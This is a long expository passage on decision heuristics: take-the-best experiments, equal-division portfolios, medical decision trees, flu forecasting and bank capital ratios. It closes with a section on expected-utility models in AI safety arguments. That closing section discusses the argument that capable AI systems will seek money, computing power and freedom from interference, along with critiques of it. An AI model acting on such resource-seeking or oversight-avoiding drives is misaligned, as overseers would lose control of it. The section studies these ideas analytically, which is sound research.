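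Bröder had told participants how valid each cue was and let them buy the cues only in that order, which may have pushed them towards take-the-best. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, removed both of these aids in 2003. Their participants practised on 60 pairs of shares and then made 120 choices, paying 1p for each cue and buying the cues in any order. The table gives how often participants bought another cue after finding one that told the shares apart, which breaks take-the-best's stopping rule:

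| Experiment | Participants | Share of trials with an unnecessary purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with 10p for a correct choice | 8 | 64% |
| 1, with 5p for a correct choice | 8 | 15% |
| 2, with 5p and a hint about the order of the cues | 12 | 44% |
| 3, with 5p, the hint and no element of chance | 24 | 25% |

Raising the relative cost of information clearly reduced unnecessary purchases, but the 15% figure overstates how closely people followed take-the-best. Some participants in that group guessed on most trials, and others bought the cues in a poor order. Only one of the 16 people in the first experiment followed the rule completely. This was partly because of the task, since it would be hard for anyone to learn from 60 examples that one cue had a validity of 0.70 and another 0.69.

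In the second experiment, the participants Newell and Shanks classed as take-the-best users earned £4.60 on average, compared with £3.56 for the others. Some of those who kept buying cues were bothered that a share with every cue in its favour could still lose by chance.

In the third experiment, therefore, the share with the higher calculated value won every time, so take-the-best was wrong only on the eight pairs where it disagrees with the full calculation. The first cue settles 64 of the 120 pairs, the second 32, the third 16 and the fourth 8, so a participant following the rule would buy 208 cues and earn about £3.50. A participant who bought one extra cue whenever one was left, but still chose as take-the-best does, would buy 320 cues and earn about £2.40. Guessing without buying cues would earn about £3.00. Yet one participant bought all four cues on every trial and finished with £0.75.

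Newell and Shanks report that 75% of people in this experiment followed take-the-best. That percentage seems to be based only on the 16 people who ranked and searched the cues correctly, and to count one person who guessed on 86% of trials as following the rule. Eleven of the 24 participants met every requirement of the rule, allowing for occasional slips.

Eleven participants also gave the take-the-best answer on all eight critical pairs. When Newell and Shanks then showed everyone the same pairs on paper, with all the cues for free, only two did so. This is good evidence that people use the rule to save money on information, but not that they use it by default.

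### When ignoring cues is the harder choice

High prices may discourage people from buying information even when it would be worth the money. To rule this out, Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of cues the same and changed the rewards, so that take-the-best paid better in some conditions and weighted adding in others. Across 11 conditions, the correlation between the relative payoff of take-the-best and the share of people using it was 0.83. In every condition, though, a substantial minority used the less profitable rule.

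Bröder found that in games where take-the-best paid slightly better, its users were slightly more intelligent than the people who combined cues. This is the reverse of what we would expect if people used simple rules because complex ones are too demanding. In another experiment, half the participants had to count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits while they made their choices. Take-the-best again paid slightly better, but only 26% of the distracted participants used it, compared with 60% of the others.

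Bröder and Newell conclude that people can easily add up a few cues on a screen but have difficulty working out which rule gives the best results. *Fast and effective* (2018) similarly found that people who used a weighted average were more accurate and took no longer. These results weaken the claim that people need simple rules because combining evidence is too much work. But Bröder and Newell's experiments involved at most three options and six cues, and someone comparing 30 houses on 20 features might find adding up the cues much harder.

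Having to recall facts from memory also affects which rule people use. In one study, participants learned details about the suspects in an imaginary crime and later had to recall them to judge who was more likely to be guilty. Here, a distracting task made take-the-best more common, presumably because each additional fact took effort to retrieve. Retrieval took less effort when the details were presented as pictures rather than words.

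Even when information is openly displayed, studies have not identified one usual method of choosing. Pachur (2022) reviewed these studies and found very mixed results, including widespread use of rules that ignore some of the cues.

### Learning which rule pays

If choosing the rule is the difficult part, people may learn it by trial and error. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that a person has a score for each rule she knows, and uses each rule with a probability equal to its share of the total:

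pᵢ = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ),

where qᵢ is the score of rule i. After she uses a rule, she adds what it earned to its score. She doesn't have to work out costs and benefits in advance, which avoids the regress of deciding how to decide.

In four studies, participants' judgements improved with feedback, and the rule that performed best came to predict their choices best. The theory also predicted choices more accurately than three extended versions of itself and a model in which people compare each case with ones they remember.

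Rieskamp later applied the theory to an experiment by Newell, Nicola Weston and Shanks in which 24 people each judged 180 pairs of shares. Each of six cues cost 1p and a correct choice earned 7p. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1p, while guessing earned 3.5p on average, so anyone who considered the costs at the start should have bought very few cues. Yet the estimated starting probabilities in the model were 59% for weighted adding and 41% for take-the-best.

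The estimated starting scores totalled about 126p, with 52p for take-the-best and 74p for weighted adding. Suppose someone with these scores then uses take-the-best correctly ten times, each time buying two cues and keeping 5p. Its score rises to 102p, and her probability of using it rises slowly, from 41% to 58%. By the end of the real experiment, Newell and his colleagues judged that 11 people were using take-the-best, nine were weighing more of the evidence, and four were choosing more or less at random.

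The theory can also explain why people keep using a rule that no longer works best. In an experiment by Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, the payoffs changed after 80 decisions, and most participants kept the rule that had worked before, even after a hint. In Rieskamp's account, the old rule had built up a high score, and the other rule needed many successes to catch up. Bröder and Newell suggest instead that people chose a rule at the start and then followed it out of habit. They point out that participants' decisions sped up after the first 10 to 20 trials and didn't slow down when the payoffs changed.

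*The Environment Matters* provides more evidence that people begin by combining cues. The study's 240 participants worked alone or in pairs, and they did better from the start when weighted adding was the best method. When take-the-best was better, they had to learn to use it, and pairs learned faster than individuals.

All these studies begin with a short list of rules that the researchers supply. Rieskamp and Otto's theory explains how someone could come to prefer one rule on the list within a task, but not where the rules come from or how she would choose among them in an unfamiliar situation.

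### Fast or frugal

Take-the-best uses little information, so its supporters usually describe it as fast as well as frugal. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested this by telling people which rule to use. In their first experiment, 206 people compared the economic prospects of two countries on seven cues. Colour-coded ticks and crosses showed which country was ahead. The cues appeared in a new order on every trial, and take-the-best and tallying always gave different answers.

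Without time pressure, people using take-the-best were slower than people who tallied. With a limit of two seconds per choice, take-the-best users followed their rule much less often, while those who tallied did about as well as before. Someone tallying could see at a glance which country had more ticks, but someone using take-the-best had to find the most important cue, check it, and perhaps look for the next one. Take-the-best seemed harder even during practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded 26 of the 99 people assigned to it for poor performance or too many missed deadlines, compared with one of the 107 who tallied.

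A second experiment with 194 people reversed the result. The cues now appeared in order of importance, and pairs of words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the coloured symbols. Take-the-best became the faster rule and held up better under time pressure.

How quickly people can apply a rule depends on how the information is laid out as well as how much of it the rule uses. A researcher therefore can't assume that people in a hurry will use the rule with the fewest cues. The participants were told which rule to use, so the experiments don't show which one they would have chosen.

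### The recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer claimed in 2002 that a person who recognises only one of two objects uses the recognition heuristic and picks that object, and that "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition". In one of their studies, American students picked the German city they recognised in about 90% of such pairs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often know other things about a city they recognise, and those things usually suggest that it is large. A student who recognises Munich and thinks about its airport, football team and beer festival will pick it over a town she has never heard of, just as someone using recognition alone would. *One-reason decision making in risky choice?* (Hilbig, 2008) raises the same problem for the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles by considering one reason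 at a time.

A better test is whether people still pick the recognised object when they know something that counts against it. Bröder and Newell cite several such studies, in which participants rarely ignored the additional information. Thorsten Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski tested the recognition heuristic under conditions that should have suited it. Recognition was a good guide to the right answer, participants knew the names from ordinary life, and they had to recall any other facts. Additional knowledge still affected the choices of half the participants.

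Gigerenzer and Goldstein replied in 2011 that many critics had tested the recognition heuristic outside its intended conditions, for example by teaching people to recognise invented names or displaying other cues on a screen. They also argued that critics should show that a rival model predicts choices better, not just that recognition fails to predict all of them. Both points are fair, but the first largely doesn't apply to the study by Pachur and his colleagues. Its results count against the claim that recognition always decides people's choices, though they are consistent with the view that it does so for about half of people.

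### Can the toolbox be wrong?

With mixed results like these, critics can object that the toolbox theory can explain anything. If a participant breaks take-the-best's stopping rule, a defender can say that she was using another heuristic.

The usual answer to the objection that the toolbox can't be tested is that each tool makes its own predictions. In the share experiments, take-the-best and the full calculation disagree on eight pairs, which can be answered in 2⁸, or 256, ways. A person who always uses the same one of these methods and makes no mistakes can produce only two of these patterns, one for each method. If she can switch methods from pair to pair, she can produce any of the 256, so her answers to those pairs can't be evidence against the toolbox. The individual rules are therefore easy to test, but testing the toolbox as a whole requires a theory that predicts when people will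 switch.

Researchers have made some progress towards explaining which rule people use. People use take-the-best more when it pays better. Experiments could have contradicted this finding, as well as Rieskamp and Otto's predictions about learning. Differences between individuals are harder to explain. Newell and Shanks note that the toolbox theory expects the environment to determine which rule people use, yet people behaved very differently when they faced the same shares and rewards. Bröder found no link between the rule people used and any of 15 aspects of personality.

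A rival theory replaces the toolbox with one adjustable method, in which a person gathers evidence until the odds in favour of one option pass a threshold. If the four cues in the share experiment are independent, they are worth odds of about 4, 3, 2.3 and 2.2 to 1. Someone whose threshold is 2 to 1 will stop at the first cue that differs between the options, as a take-the-best user would. Someone who wants 10 to 1 will continue after the best cue and stop if the next one agrees, since 4 × 3 is 12. Someone who wants 100 to 1 will look at all four cues, because together they are worth only about 62 to 1.

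A threshold that varies between people explains why some buy more information than others without requiring a separate rule for each person. A model with a variable threshold is more flexible, so it must fit the data better to justify that flexibility. Bröder and Newell report that it did so in a 2007 study by Newell and two colleagues. They acknowledge that most existing data could support either theory, because a switch of rules can look just like a change of threshold.

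### Centaur and the limits of prediction

Researchers can use machine learning to predict people's choices without first listing the rules they might follow. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and his colleagues published Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that they had trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than nearly all the specialised psychological models they compared it with.

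Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, and Centaur still predicted choices better than specialised models on some of them. It may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as people's tendency to repeat earlier answers, rather than on how people approach the task.

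Good prediction can still help researchers find what their theories leave out. Binz and his colleagues examined an experiment where people compared two products using the ratings of several experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the better experts to break ties, which is in effect tallying followed by something close to take-the-best. This rule fitted the choices better than the rules the original researchers had considered, but not as well as Centaur.

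Binz and his colleagues then looked for what the new rule had left out by examining the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. They replaced the rule's two steps, counting the ratings and then considering the experts, with a weighted mixture of both. This formula fitted about as well as Centaur and was much easier to understand, but it still describes only which product people choose. Testing whether people count the ratings before considering the experts would require hiding the ratings and recording which ones they look up, or timing their answers.

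## Simple rules tested in investment, medicine, forecasting and banking

To find out whether people should use simple rules when money or lives are at stake, researchers have compared these rules with statistical models on past records of share prices, hospital patients, flu cases and bank failures. In most of these comparisons, the researchers work out what decision or forecast each method would have produced at the time and then look up what happened.

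### Equal division among assets

The simplest way to spread money over N assets is to put 1/N of it into each, and to restore the equal shares from time to time as prices move. This needs no data at all. The usual rival is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. An investor who uses it estimates each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. She then chooses the shares that maximise

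(expected return) − (γ/2) × (variance of return),

where γ expresses how much she dislikes risk. If her estimates were exact, no other division would score higher.

Markowitz didn't use this method for his own retirement savings, which he split 50-50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes Gigerenzer's explanation that Markowitz expected to feel stupid if the market soared without him or crashed with his money in it.

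DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. In the main test, each model made its estimates from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and earned the next month's return. The researchers then moved everything forward a month and repeated the process. They used three measures:

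- **The Sharpe ratio** is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.
- **The certainty-equivalent return** is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one.
- **Turnover** is how much trading the method requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures. Several were designed to cope with unreliable estimates, so the result applies to more than the original 1952 method. But it doesn't show that the models were worse, and equal division didn't win every comparison.

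### Why small errors ruin an optimised portfolio

An optimiser with 25 assets needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 estimates in all. With 50 assets it needs 1,325. Equal division needs no estimates, so its weights have no variance from sample to sample, though they may have a large bias.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, their draft of the paper, show how little error it takes to do serious damage. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half in each. Now suppose that the investor overestimates the first asset's return as 9%. The formula gives the two assets weights in proportion to

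9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

These add up to 0.17, and dividing each by that total gives 635% and −535%. For every $100 she has, she should borrow and sell $535 worth of the second asset and put $635 into the first. Her true expected return is still 8%, because both assets return 8%, but the standard deviation of her portfolio rises from about 20% to 26%.

An error of this size is common. The difference between the two assets' yearly returns has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so an estimate of the average difference from ten years of data has a standard error of 0.9 points. If yearly returns follow a bell curve, she will see a gap of at least one point, in either direction, in about a quarter of such decades.

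### Three thousand months

DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that the basic optimiser would need around 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer restates the second figure as "five hundred years".

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reach nearly the same figures from theory. If S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and equal division achieves a share δ of it, their result implies that the optimiser needs roughly

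(1 + δ²/S²) / (1 − δ²)

months of data per asset. They take S to be about 0.144, which is close to the US stock market's record, and δ to be 85%. This gives about 129 months per asset, or 3,200 months for 25 assets. With only 120 months, the same theory implies that the optimiser would achieve about 27% of the best possible ratio.

The answer depends heavily on δ. If equal division achieved only half the best possible ratio, the optimiser would need about 17 months of data per asset, or 36 years for 25 assets. The 500-year figure follows from assuming that equal division is already nearly as good as possible, so it doesn't apply to investing in general. The calculation also assumes that the market behaves in the same way throughout, which is implausible over five centuries. Collins used to repeat the figure but decided to stop.

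Yuan and Zhou also explain that equal division should do well when all the assets rise and fall with one common factor, such as the whole market, and their remaining movements are mostly independent. Spreading money over many assets then cancels out the independent movements and leaves the common factor, which is the best anyone can do. In a simulation where the best possible yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.50, equal division reached 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with 50. The theory of ecological rationality depends on conditions like this one, which researchers can check before they see which method does best. Large American shares don't seem to meet it exactly. When Yuan and Zhou sorted them into ten groups by company size, the best division in hindsight had a ratio of 0.97, compared with about 0.55 for equal division of the individual shares. Part of that gap comes from hindsight, since no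 investor could have known the best division in advance.

### In defence of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) blames the estimates rather than the optimiser. In one of their examples, cited by Collins, the S&P 500's return over the 60 months to February 2009 was −5.66%, while a major bond index had returned about 3%. Anyone who took these figures as forecasts would expect shares to lose money, which no sensible investor would assume after a crash. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer records, or made up plausible expected returns, the optimised portfolios beat equal division.

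The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In their draft, DeMiguel and colleagues also attribute most of the damage to poor estimates of expected returns. An investor who replaces her data with a plausible assumption has adopted a strong prior, and she is ignoring information as users of simple rules do. One difficulty is that people who choose plausible assumptions for past decades already know roughly how shares performed in them.

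Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their case in *In Defense of Optimization*, on the website of State Street, a financial company where two of them work. They write that the case for equal division implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless. It doesn't, because information can be valuable and still contain too much noise for a particular formula. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, give a better account of when optimization helps. They find that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from mean-variance methods. This leaves open the question of who has that ability.

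Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study on six data sets that ran to 2023. Their optimising strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 cases, compared with five in the original. They tested 12 strategies on each data set, or 72 tests in all. If there were no real differences, about seven of these would pass the loosest threshold, 10%, by chance. Some of the gains are therefore probably real, but no strategy beat equal division on every data set.

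On the industry data, the basic optimiser did much better with a longer record. Its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.06 when it used the last ten years, against 0.22 for equal division, but rose to 0.39 when Gelmini and Uberti had it use all the earlier months. This supports Kritzman and colleagues. On the S&P sector data, though, the longer record didn't help, and the optimiser stayed well behind equal division.

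### Newer portfolio methods

Yuan and Zhou tried mixing equal division with other portfolios. One was the basic optimiser's. The other was the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores expected returns and only tries to reduce risk. They sorted American shares into groups by company size, used 360 months of data for each estimate, and tested the results from 2003 to early 2022. The yearly Sharpe ratios were:

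| Number of groups | Equal division | Basic optimiser | Equal division mixed with optimiser | Equal division mixed with minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

With 20 groups, the basic optimiser beat equal division with only 18 months of data per asset, far fewer than the 129-month figure suggested. It did badly with 50 or more groups. To two decimal places, the minimum-variance mixture never did worse than equal division, but Yuan and Zhou note that shorter records weren't enough to produce these results.

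Yuan and Zhou also mixed equal division with portfolios that machine-learning models had chosen from large sets of company characteristics. From 1997 to 2020, this raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.52 to as much as 1.26, or from 0.51 to 1.08 without the smallest companies. The models used information that equal division and the ordinary optimisers did not, so the gain isn't evidence about how best to use past returns. Yuan and Zhou warn that the gain may shrink over time.

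A different approach is to limit the number of assets before optimising. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate how many assets an investor should hold, given how much data she has. For their main methods and typical share correlations, the number of assets should be slightly less than half the number of months of data, so someone with 120 months should hold fewer than 60 assets. On seven data sets with about 100 assets each, limiting the number this way beat optimising over all the assets in almost 90% of the configurations they tried. With some ways of picking the assets, it also consistently beat equal division. The method is still optimisation, but it works by ignoring a large part of the available investments.

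### Three questions about chest pain

In 1997 the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr published a rule for deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit or to a regular nursing bed. The doctor asks up to three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, one part of the trace of each heartbeat? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
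2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient gets a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other warning signs? One is enough for the coronary care unit. Otherwise the patient gets a regular bed.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree, since at least one answer to each question ends the process. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) reports that hospitals in Michigan used the tree, and that it predicted heart attacks more accurately than the doctors' judgement or a logistic regression model.

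Greater accuracy could mean catching more heart attacks, filling fewer beds unnecessarily, or both. The hit rate is the share of heart-attack patients the doctor sends to the unit, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other patients sent there. Neither rate means much alone, since a doctor who sent a random 90% of patients to the unit would catch 90% of the heart attacks.

The order of the exits determines the balance between the two errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three signs appears in 80% of heart-attack patients and 30% of the others, independently. The same three questions can then give very different results:

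| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign is enough for the unit | 99% | 66% |
| First sign is enough; otherwise both of the others | 93% | 36% |
| First sign is necessary, plus either of the others | 77% | 15% |
| All three signs are necessary | 51% | 3% |

Green and Mehr's tree has the second form. If 15 of every 100 patients are having a heart attack, switching to the first form would catch about one more of them and send 25 more patients who are not having one to the unit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the unit's beds cost and what happens to patients in regular beds. Shenghua Luan and two colleagues proved in 2011 that, other things being equal, moving the exits that raise the alarm to earlier questions always gives a tree more hits and more false alarms. In their simulations, trees with suitable exits beat models designed to find the best threshold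 until those models had learned from around 500 cases.

The 1997 comparison is weak evidence of how well the tree would do now, because hospitals have since come to rely on blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A newer simple rule, the HEART score, includes troponin. Much as in tallying, the doctor adds up zero, one or two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin level. In 2013 Barbra Backus and colleagues tested the score on more than 2,000 patients with chest pain in the Netherlands, and it identified those at risk better than two older scores did. This result supports simple rules in emergency medicine, but it doesn't validate Green and Mehr's tree.

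### The last known number of flu cases

Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used internet searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear, so a good estimate would have let health services see an outbreak earlier.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek, Marcus Buckmann and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence*, compared Google's model with a rule that uses one number. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent official share. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by about 0.2 percentage points on average, and Google's model by nearly 0.4.

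Google's model was a weak benchmark. It had missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It also did not use recent official figures, the only data the simple rule used. So the comparison was partly between two sources of information, not just between a simple and a complex method.

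Lazer and colleagues had already made the more useful comparison, testing Google's model against a model based on older official figures and against a combination of the two. In the period they studied, the average error was nearly 0.5 points for Google's model, about 0.3 for the model based on official figures, and a little over 0.2 for the combination. The searches therefore contained useful information that neither Google's model alone nor the one-number rule exploited. In 2015 Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published ARGO, a model that combined searches with official figures and was more accurate than either Google's model or the last official figure.

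The one-number rule also always lags behind changes in flu levels. If the share of visits rises from 2% to 3% to 4% in successive weeks and the figures arrive a week late, the rule predicts 2% for the second week and 3% for the third. It does well on average because flu usually changes little from one week to the next, but it can never predict a rapid rise in cases, and hospitals most need a forecast just before one.

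### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses before its creditors lose anything. Since the Basel agreement of 1988, regulators have compared this capital with the bank's assets weighted by risk. A simpler measure, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by total unweighted assets.

Suppose a bank has £3 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets: £60 billion in government bonds, £30 billion in mortgages and £10 billion in company loans. Under the original Basel weights of 0%, 50% and 100%, its risk-weighted assets are £25 billion. Its risk-weighted capital ratio is 12%, which looks safe, but its leverage ratio is only 3%. A 10% loss on the mortgages would use up all its capital.

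David Aikman and colleagues (2014), from the Bank of England and Gigerenzer's institute, tested both measures in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*. Using end-2006 data on more than a hundred of the world's largest banks, they compared how well each measure distinguished banks that failed in the financial crisis, including those that governments rescued, from those that survived. The leverage ratio did better. They attribute this to a shortage of data, as in the computer contests, because severe banking crises are too rare to provide good estimates of the risk weights.

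Another explanation is that banks had spent years adapting to the risk-weighted measure. Banks that had to meet it could gain by choosing assets whose official weight understated their real risk, as many did with highly rated mortgage securities before 2008. Where regulators let banks calculate weights from their own models, banks could also gain by choosing a favourable model. In 2006, regulators limited leverage in only a few countries, such as the United States and Canada, so most banks had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios.

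Banks would have a reason to game the leverage ratio once regulators began to enforce it. The bank in the example could sell all its government bonds and lend the £60 billion to risky companies. Its leverage ratio would still be 3%, while its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 12% to about 3.5%. A bank can also make either ratio look better by moving risks into separate companies that don't appear in its accounts.

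The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. In *The More the Merrier?* (2021), Marcus Buckmann and colleagues examined how large banks' ratios in 2005 and 2006 related to later failures. When thresholds were set to catch a high proportion of the failures, combining a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding gave fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone. A rule with three thresholds is still simple, but one of them depends on the risk weights that the leverage ratio was supposed to make unnecessary.

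### Selected successes and changing conditions

Field comparisons of this kind, unlike the earlier computer contests, can test how a method copes when conditions change after the period it learned from. Haley (2025), in *Sector-Level Out-of-Sample Performance of the Naive and Sharpe Portfolios*, split American share data at April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. After that point, equal division had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than an optimised portfolio in ten of eleven sectors. But this is one unusual break, so it can't show how often a simple rule will cope better with change.

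Researchers also choose which comparisons to make and publish. A few data sets can give a biased picture, so Li used many to compare equal division with 13 optimising rules that others had claimed were better. Collins cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues, which found that most of the published advantage of optimisation disappears after correction for data snooping (searching through many methods and data sets for one that happens to work).

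Supporters of simple rules can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues open their review with the "Keys to the White House", a tallying rule for American presidential elections. The historian Allan Lichtman, who developed it, asks 13 true-or-false questions and predicts that the party in power will win if at least eight answers favour it. The rule had picked nine of the ten winners from 1984 to 2020. But many people forecast elections, and if 100 of them tossed coins, about one would get at least nine out of ten right. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost.

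A rule that needs no numerical estimates can still require choices that determine the result. Someone who splits her money equally and is offered two bond funds and three share funds could count five assets and put 60% in shares, or count two kinds of asset and put 50% in shares. Published tests rarely measure how well ordinary investors would make this choice, because experts have already chosen the list of assets.

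Testing a rule on old records can't show how people will react to it. Wang and colleagues describe a three-question tree for soldiers deciding whether an approaching vehicle carries a suicide attacker. Reports of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan suggest that the tree could have reduced the 204 civilian casualties by more than 60%. That estimate assumes drivers would have behaved the same way if soldiers had used the tree. Attackers who learned which signs soldiers looked for could have avoided showing them, just as banks can rearrange their assets to suit whichever ratio the regulator enforces.

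## Ideal-agent models in arguments about AI

Many writers on AI safety model a future AI system as a consistent Bayesian that maximises expected utility. They use this ideal-agent model for different purposes, which call for different evidence. Suppose a company is developing an AI agent that sells houses for its clients. Someone who claims that this agent "maximises expected utility" could mean four things:

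| Reading | Claim about the house-selling agent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | As it becomes more capable, its choices will come to fit consistent goals about results in the world | Capable agents that stay inconsistent, or that have other kinds of goals |
| Design target | Its developers should build it to maximise expected utility | Another design that serves people better or more safely |
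| As-if description | Probabilities and utilities summarise its choices, whatever goes on inside it | A summary no shorter than a list of the choices, and no better at predicting new ones |
| Limiting case | With more computing power, it would get closer to an ideal agent | An ideal that no machine could approach, or that has no clear meaning for a real machine |

A developer could reject expected utility as a design target and still expect competition to produce agents that maximise it.

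### The predictive argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the prediction. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design based on von Neumann's work in economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that such systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions unless someone deliberately prevented it. One of his examples, in the talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is a chess-playing system that is also meant to play checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to choose between the games, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other.

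The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more people for less money. If he leaves no such improvement available, he will act as if saving a life had a single price, even if he has no price in mind. He will fund options that cost less than that per life and refuse those that cost more, except when an option is too large for his remaining budget.

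The full argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose choices fit no consistent set of probabilities and utilities will sometimes give up something it wants for nothing, as the victim of a money pump does.
2. Such losses make it less capable. Developers keep the more capable systems, and a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove the fault.
3. Capable systems will therefore choose as if they were maximising expected utility, at least approximately.
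4. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal about the state of the world, so these systems will tend to seek them.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He expects only that people won't be able to spot inconsistencies in a machine far more intelligent than they are. Similarly, a strong chess program makes mistakes, but an amateur can't beat it by waiting for one.

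### Agents that leave some options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes one kind of theorem as showing that an agent without a consistent preference ordering must be using a strategy that another one beats. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that nobody has proved this of agents that don't maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom, so it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

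Such an agent can also protect itself. The house seller who couldn't rank her two offers risked swapping one for the other, then swapping back at a loss of $50. Thornley suggests that an artificial agent could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy prevents the second swap without making the agent act against its preferences, since the agent doesn't prefer the reduced offer to the one it holds.

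Critics object that an offer the agent can no longer accept gives it no reason to refuse the reduced one. They raise the same objection to other forms of resolute choice. Thornley replies that the dispute is about what advanced machines will do. This seems right, because a machine that follows the policy doesn't lose the $50, so training has no loss to correct, whether or not the machine has a good reason to refuse.

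Another argument for completeness starts from missed gains. In 2023 the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell considered an agent made up of parts that can each veto a change. Suppose one part of the house-selling agent cares only about the price and another only about speed. One swap raises the price by $3,000 but delays the sale by a week. Another lowers the price by $1,000 but brings the sale forward by three weeks. The agent refuses both swaps, because the part that cares about speed vetoes the first and the part that cares about price vetoes the second.

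Suppose the agent will be offered one of these swaps, each with a 50% chance. If its parts agree in advance to accept whichever one comes, then on average the price rises by $1,000 and the sale happens a week sooner. Both parts gain, and their agreement in effect sets an exchange rate between time and money. This gives an agent a reason to fill gaps in its ranking even if nobody is trying to exploit it, but only if its parts can foresee such offers and keep their agreement.

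### When consistency is worth its cost

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that inconsistency can make an agent exploitable, but doubts that training or competition will remove all of it. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member's own preferences are consistent:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
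|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Z | X | Y |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face strong competition, yet their boards still vote this way, so either the risk from such cycles is small or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

Consistency helps only against someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the necessary trades. It gives no protection against a swindler who lies or an investor who knows more about the market. Making an agent consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at finance, and full consistency is intractable for an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world.

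An AI system that trains its own successor may have a further reason to tolerate inconsistency. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. By the original system's preferences, the successor would then be paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. The experiments on preference reversals fit this view because most participants stopped making inconsistent choices after a few quick, costly trades.

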